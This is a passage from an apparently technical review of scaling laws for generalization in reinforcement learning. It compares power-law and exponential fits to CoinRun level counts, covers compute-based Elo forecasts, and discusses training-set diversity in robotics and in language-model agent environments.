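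The exponential fits the full data better than a power law does. Fitted to all eight Nature-CNN points, with c at about 5,300 levels, it comes within 25% of every measured gap. It explains 98% of the variance in the logarithm of the gap, compared with 82% for the best power law, which predicts nearly double the measured gap at both ends of the range. The difference is larger on RandomMazes, where the exponential explains 99% of the variance and the power law 74%, with c at about 20,600 mazes. For IMPALA-CNN, the exponential fits the five gaps above 1 point very well, with c at about 1,400.

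The results from *Understanding RL Vision*, which extend to 100,000 CoinRun levels, are evidence against exponential decay, even when the curve is fitted to later points. An exponential through the gaps at 3,000 and 10,000 levels predicts a gap of 0.02 points at 30,000, but the measured gap was 0.75. A power law fits better from 3,000 levels on. The exponents between successive measurements are 1.3, 0.9 and 1.2, and a power law through the points at 3,000 and 30,000 predicts a gap of 0.20 at 100,000, close to the measured 0.17. Below 1,000 levels, however, the exponents are only 0.1 and 0.2.

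This agent's gap may follow a power law once it has started to fall quickly, but the evidence is only four points, in a range chosen after seeing the results. A curve with a bend would fit the whole range, but it needs at least four constants: a height, a slope on each side of the bend, and the position of the bend. With seven or eight points, such a curve can fit almost anything. It also doesn't help forecast the gap from small training sets, because the points before the bend contain little information about where the bend will be.

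### Gaps smaller than the noise

The smallest gaps are the least reliable, but they strongly influence a fit on a logarithmic axis. The agents trained on unlimited levels indicate the size of the noise, because their true gap must be very close to zero. Their measured gaps were 0.83 points for Nature-CNN, −0.18 for IMPALA-CNN and −0.53 in RandomMazes. A measured gap of less than about 1 point could therefore be noise alone.

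IMPALA-CNN's gap at 16,000 levels was 0.27 points. If the training and test scores are independent, the spread across the five runs implies a standard error of about 0.31, so the true gap could easily be zero or twice the measured value. This makes the exponent of 1.6 for the last step in IMPALA-CNN's column very uncertain. Nature-CNN's last exponent is also uncertain, since raising its gap at 16,000 levels by one standard error changes the exponent to 1.2, and lowering it by one changes the exponent to 2.1. Even so, the exponent's rise from 0.1 to more than 1 is much too large to be noise.

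Negative gaps cause a different problem, because they have no logarithm. In RandomMazes, the measured gaps at 128,000 and 256,000 mazes were −0.04 and −0.24. The fits above leave these out, which would bend the curve upwards if any small gaps that happened to come out positive were kept. A better method would fit the gaps directly, not their logarithms, and give noisy points less weight.

More test episodes would not reduce the standard error much, because most of the variation is between training runs. Reducing it to 0.1 for IMPALA-CNN at 16,000 levels would take about 50 runs instead of five.

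### Why return is awkward to fit

A power law grows without limit as the number of training levels N shrinks, but the gap between two success rates cannot exceed 100 percentage points. The best-fitting power law for Nature-CNN gives a gap of more than 900 points for an agent trained on one level. The real limit is far below 100, because an agent can complete some new levels without having learned much. Any curve for the gap must therefore flatten at small N, and a power law fitted there will be too shallow.

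Return also need not change smoothly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses StarPilot as an example. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some ability to aim and dodge to reach a mean return of 5 or 10, but little more ability to reach 15 or 20. A plot of return against training therefore has steep and flat stretches that come from the scoring rules as much as from the learning.

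For CoinRun, they found a measure that behaves better, the ratio of failures to successes. If R is the mean return out of 10, the ratio is

F = (10 − R) / R

The ratio of failures to successes is 1 for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.01 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. As training compute grew, this ratio fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent of 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode.

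The same measure does not produce a straight line as the number of training levels changes. For IMPALA-CNN's success on new levels in the original CoinRun, the local exponents are 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The curve steepens and then flattens because even agents trained on unlimited levels fail 1.7% of the time after 256M timesteps, and adding levels without more training will not take the ratio below that.

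Another popular curve is the log-sigmoid, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of N. If the curve is a standard logistic that rises towards 100%, the ratio of failures to successes is exactly a power law in N. IMPALA-CNN's results rule that out for the CoinRun sweep, although an S-curve with a lower ceiling might fit. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits a log-sigmoid closely to the scores of five language-model agents as they spend hours working on 134 tasks. It measures time spent in the environment, not the number of environments, so its good fit is no evidence about level counts either way.

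### Forecasts from compute

Most games have no convenient ratio like CoinRun's, so Hilton and colleagues measured performance in units of compute. They trained networks of many sizes and defined an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute with which any of these networks reaches the agent's mean return. If reaching a return of 15 takes at least a certain number of operations, then every agent that scores 15 has that intrinsic performance, however it was trained, so the scoring rules no longer matter.

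Writing I for intrinsic performance, P for the number of parameters in the network and E for the number of timesteps, they found that

I^(−β) = (P_c / P)^(α_P) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where the other symbols are positive constants fitted for each game. The first term is the cost of having too small a network, and the second is the cost of too little experience. When one term is much larger than the other, improving the smaller one hardly helps.

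The equation fitted well for CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot in both difficulty modes, with networks from 1/64 to 8 times the usual size and runs of 200M timesteps. It also held for a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. The researchers had to leave out the first part of each run, and they warn against relying on the exact exponents. The method can estimate how quickly an untested network would reach a known return, but it cannot predict returns higher than those of the best agent in the experiment.

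Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made forecasts of that second kind in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected win rate. StarPilot is a single-player game, so the researchers had every agent play the same 1,024 reserved levels and compared their returns. On each level, the agent with the higher return wins, and a tie counts as half a win for both. Random play gets a rating of zero.

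They trained agents with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, in StarPilot and in Craftax, a survival game with generated worlds. With C as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the best rating in StarPilot followed

Elo = 241 × log₁₀(C) − 3186

so ten times as much compute produces an agent that should beat the earlier one on about 80% of levels. The researchers fitted the line to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations and then tested it on larger ones.

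| Game | Operations | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1151.5 | 1110.7 | 5.8 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1392.5 | 1312.3 | 11.3 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2043.0 | 2087.5 | −6.4 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2266.8 | 2185.9 | 11.4 |

These are good forecasts for a hundredfold increase in compute, though both were too high at the largest scale. Similar lines fitted to mean return did much worse. In StarPilot the line fitted the small runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

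The overall trend in Craftax also hides an irregularity. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at three times that compute, and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is the interference between skills that Schaul and colleagues described. In the middle period, the agents were learning to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, so they were replacing one skill with another and had less use for a larger network. The researchers conclude that one law is unlikely to hold for every environment.

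These results do not establish a scaling law for the number of training levels. Neither study varied that number or lists a cap on it among its settings, so the agents presumably saw new levels throughout training. More compute therefore changes several things at once. Zheng and colleagues' fit implies that the best use of ten times the compute in StarPilot is a network that needs about 2.8 times as much compute to run, trained on about 3.6 times as many timesteps. If episodes stay the same length, the agent also sees about 3.6 times as many levels. The equation cannot separate these effects, and it does not predict how an agent limited to 500 levels would perform.

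Elo could still be useful for comparing agents trained on different numbers of levels. Agents trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels could all play the same new levels, and their ratings might follow a smoother curve than their returns. The generalization gap is harder to express in Elo, which compares different agents on the same levels, because the gap is the difference between one agent's performance on its training levels and on new ones.

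### Counting rooms and robots

Robotics researchers have fitted power laws to the number of training places and objects, which is closer to a level count. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a robot arm learned to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its pad by copying human demonstrations. The demonstrations came from up to 32 real places, each with a different object, and the robot was tested in eight new places with new objects. Its shortfall from a perfect score fell approximately as a power law in the number of training places, objects, or place-object pairs.

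Adding demonstrations in the same places helped only at first. With 32 pairs, the scores levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Similarly, extra recordings of the same 200 Procgen levels barely narrowed the gap.

The study extrapolates its curve to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs of place and object to reach a score of 0.99. The researchers did not test this prediction, which is a 37-fold extrapolation from six points (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs), and the CoinRun curves show that even a shorter extrapolation can be badly wrong. Using a power law also means assuming that the shortfall eventually falls to zero. The researchers recognized that some errors might remain however much data they collected, but six points were too few to estimate how many. If those errors kept the robot's score 2% below perfect, it could not reach 0.99 with any number of pairs.

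A room is a much larger unit than a game level, with its own lighting, furniture and clutter, and someone has to go there to record the demonstrations. No generator guarantees that the test rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. The robot also started with a vision network pretrained on a huge collection of images. Without that pretraining, the same network scored 0.03 on the pouring task instead of 0.90. A Procgen agent has to learn visual features from its training levels alone, which may be one reason it needs thousands of levels when the robot needed 32 rooms.

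Robot bodies can be generated like levels. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used 1,012 simulated robots that differ in size, leg proportions, number of knees and range of motion, and held out a fifth of them for testing. The researchers trained a separate expert for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one network to copy the experts for varying shares of the training robots. As in Procgen, the number of training bodies needed depended on the task. Results on the held-out robots levelled off at about 100 training bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots, but were still improving for humanoids, which fall over more easily, when the training bodies ran out.

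That study uses "scaling law" to mean the hypothesis that more training bodies improve results on new ones, not an equation. Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues tested this hypothesis with 25, 50, 75 and 100 training robots in *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) and also found that more helped. When the robots had to walk uphill, a network with memory gained more from each increase than the same kind of network without it. An exponent measured with one network may therefore not apply to another, as the two CoinRun networks also show. *OmniAct* (2026) reports continued gains on new simulated bodies from still larger collections of training bodies.

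Unlike a Procgen agent, which never sees its level's seed, the networks in both locomotion studies receive data about the robot they control, such as the mass of its limbs or the range of its joints. A new body also changes how every action works, whereas a new CoinRun level keeps the same physics and rearranges the obstacles.

### Counting environments for language models

Research on language models usually counts environments, which are much broader than levels. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules that determine the available actions, how the world changes and what the agent observes. By that definition, all levels of CoinRun belong to the same environment.

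*RLVE* reports gains from larger collections but tests only four sizes (1, 4, 16 and 256 environments), where each environment has its own kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. It fits no curve, and one would be hard to trust because there was only one collection of each size, and each contained all the smaller ones, so the choice of the first environment affects every point. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. In CoinRun, by contrast, most of the reduction in Nature-CNN's gap came after the first 1,000 levels.

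He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did fit equations. They converted the success rate p on held-out tasks into a loss, L = −ln p, and fitted

L = K × D^(−α) + L_∞

where D is the number of distinct environments and L_∞ is the loss that would remain however many there were. As in the CoinRun study, they kept the amount of training nearly constant. For a model with 8 billion parameters working on mathematics and code, α was 0.41. Varying the number of tasks instead gave 0.26, and repeating the same tasks more often gave 0.11.

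From smaller runs, the researchers also predicted that a larger model with four times the compute would succeed on 51.7% of held-out tasks, and it succeeded on 51.3%. This is the most successful forecast in any of these studies that count environments. But it combines the effects of the number of environments, the number of tasks, the amount of repetition and the size of the model, so it does not test the curve for environments alone. Only 384 of the 500 environments in the final run had distinct rules. The researchers stand by the order of the exponents, but not their exact values.

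Their most relevant result for Procgen separates three kinds of variety. New "worlds", such as a different code repository or app, gave an exponent of 0.44. New rules or tools within a world gave 0.28 in the areas where they could measure both. New content under unchanged rules, such as another problem or a starting state from a new seed, gave only 0.07. At these rates, 32 times as many seeds would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while 32 times as many worlds would remove more than three quarters.

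In CoinRun, new seeds alone raised IMPALA-CNN's success on unseen levels from 67% to 98%. In language-model training, the closest match to a new game level is a new seed under unchanged rules. It hardly helps, probably because the model has read a great deal before this training begins and learns little from another problem of a familiar kind. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, so it can learn what a saw looks like and when to jump only from its training levels.
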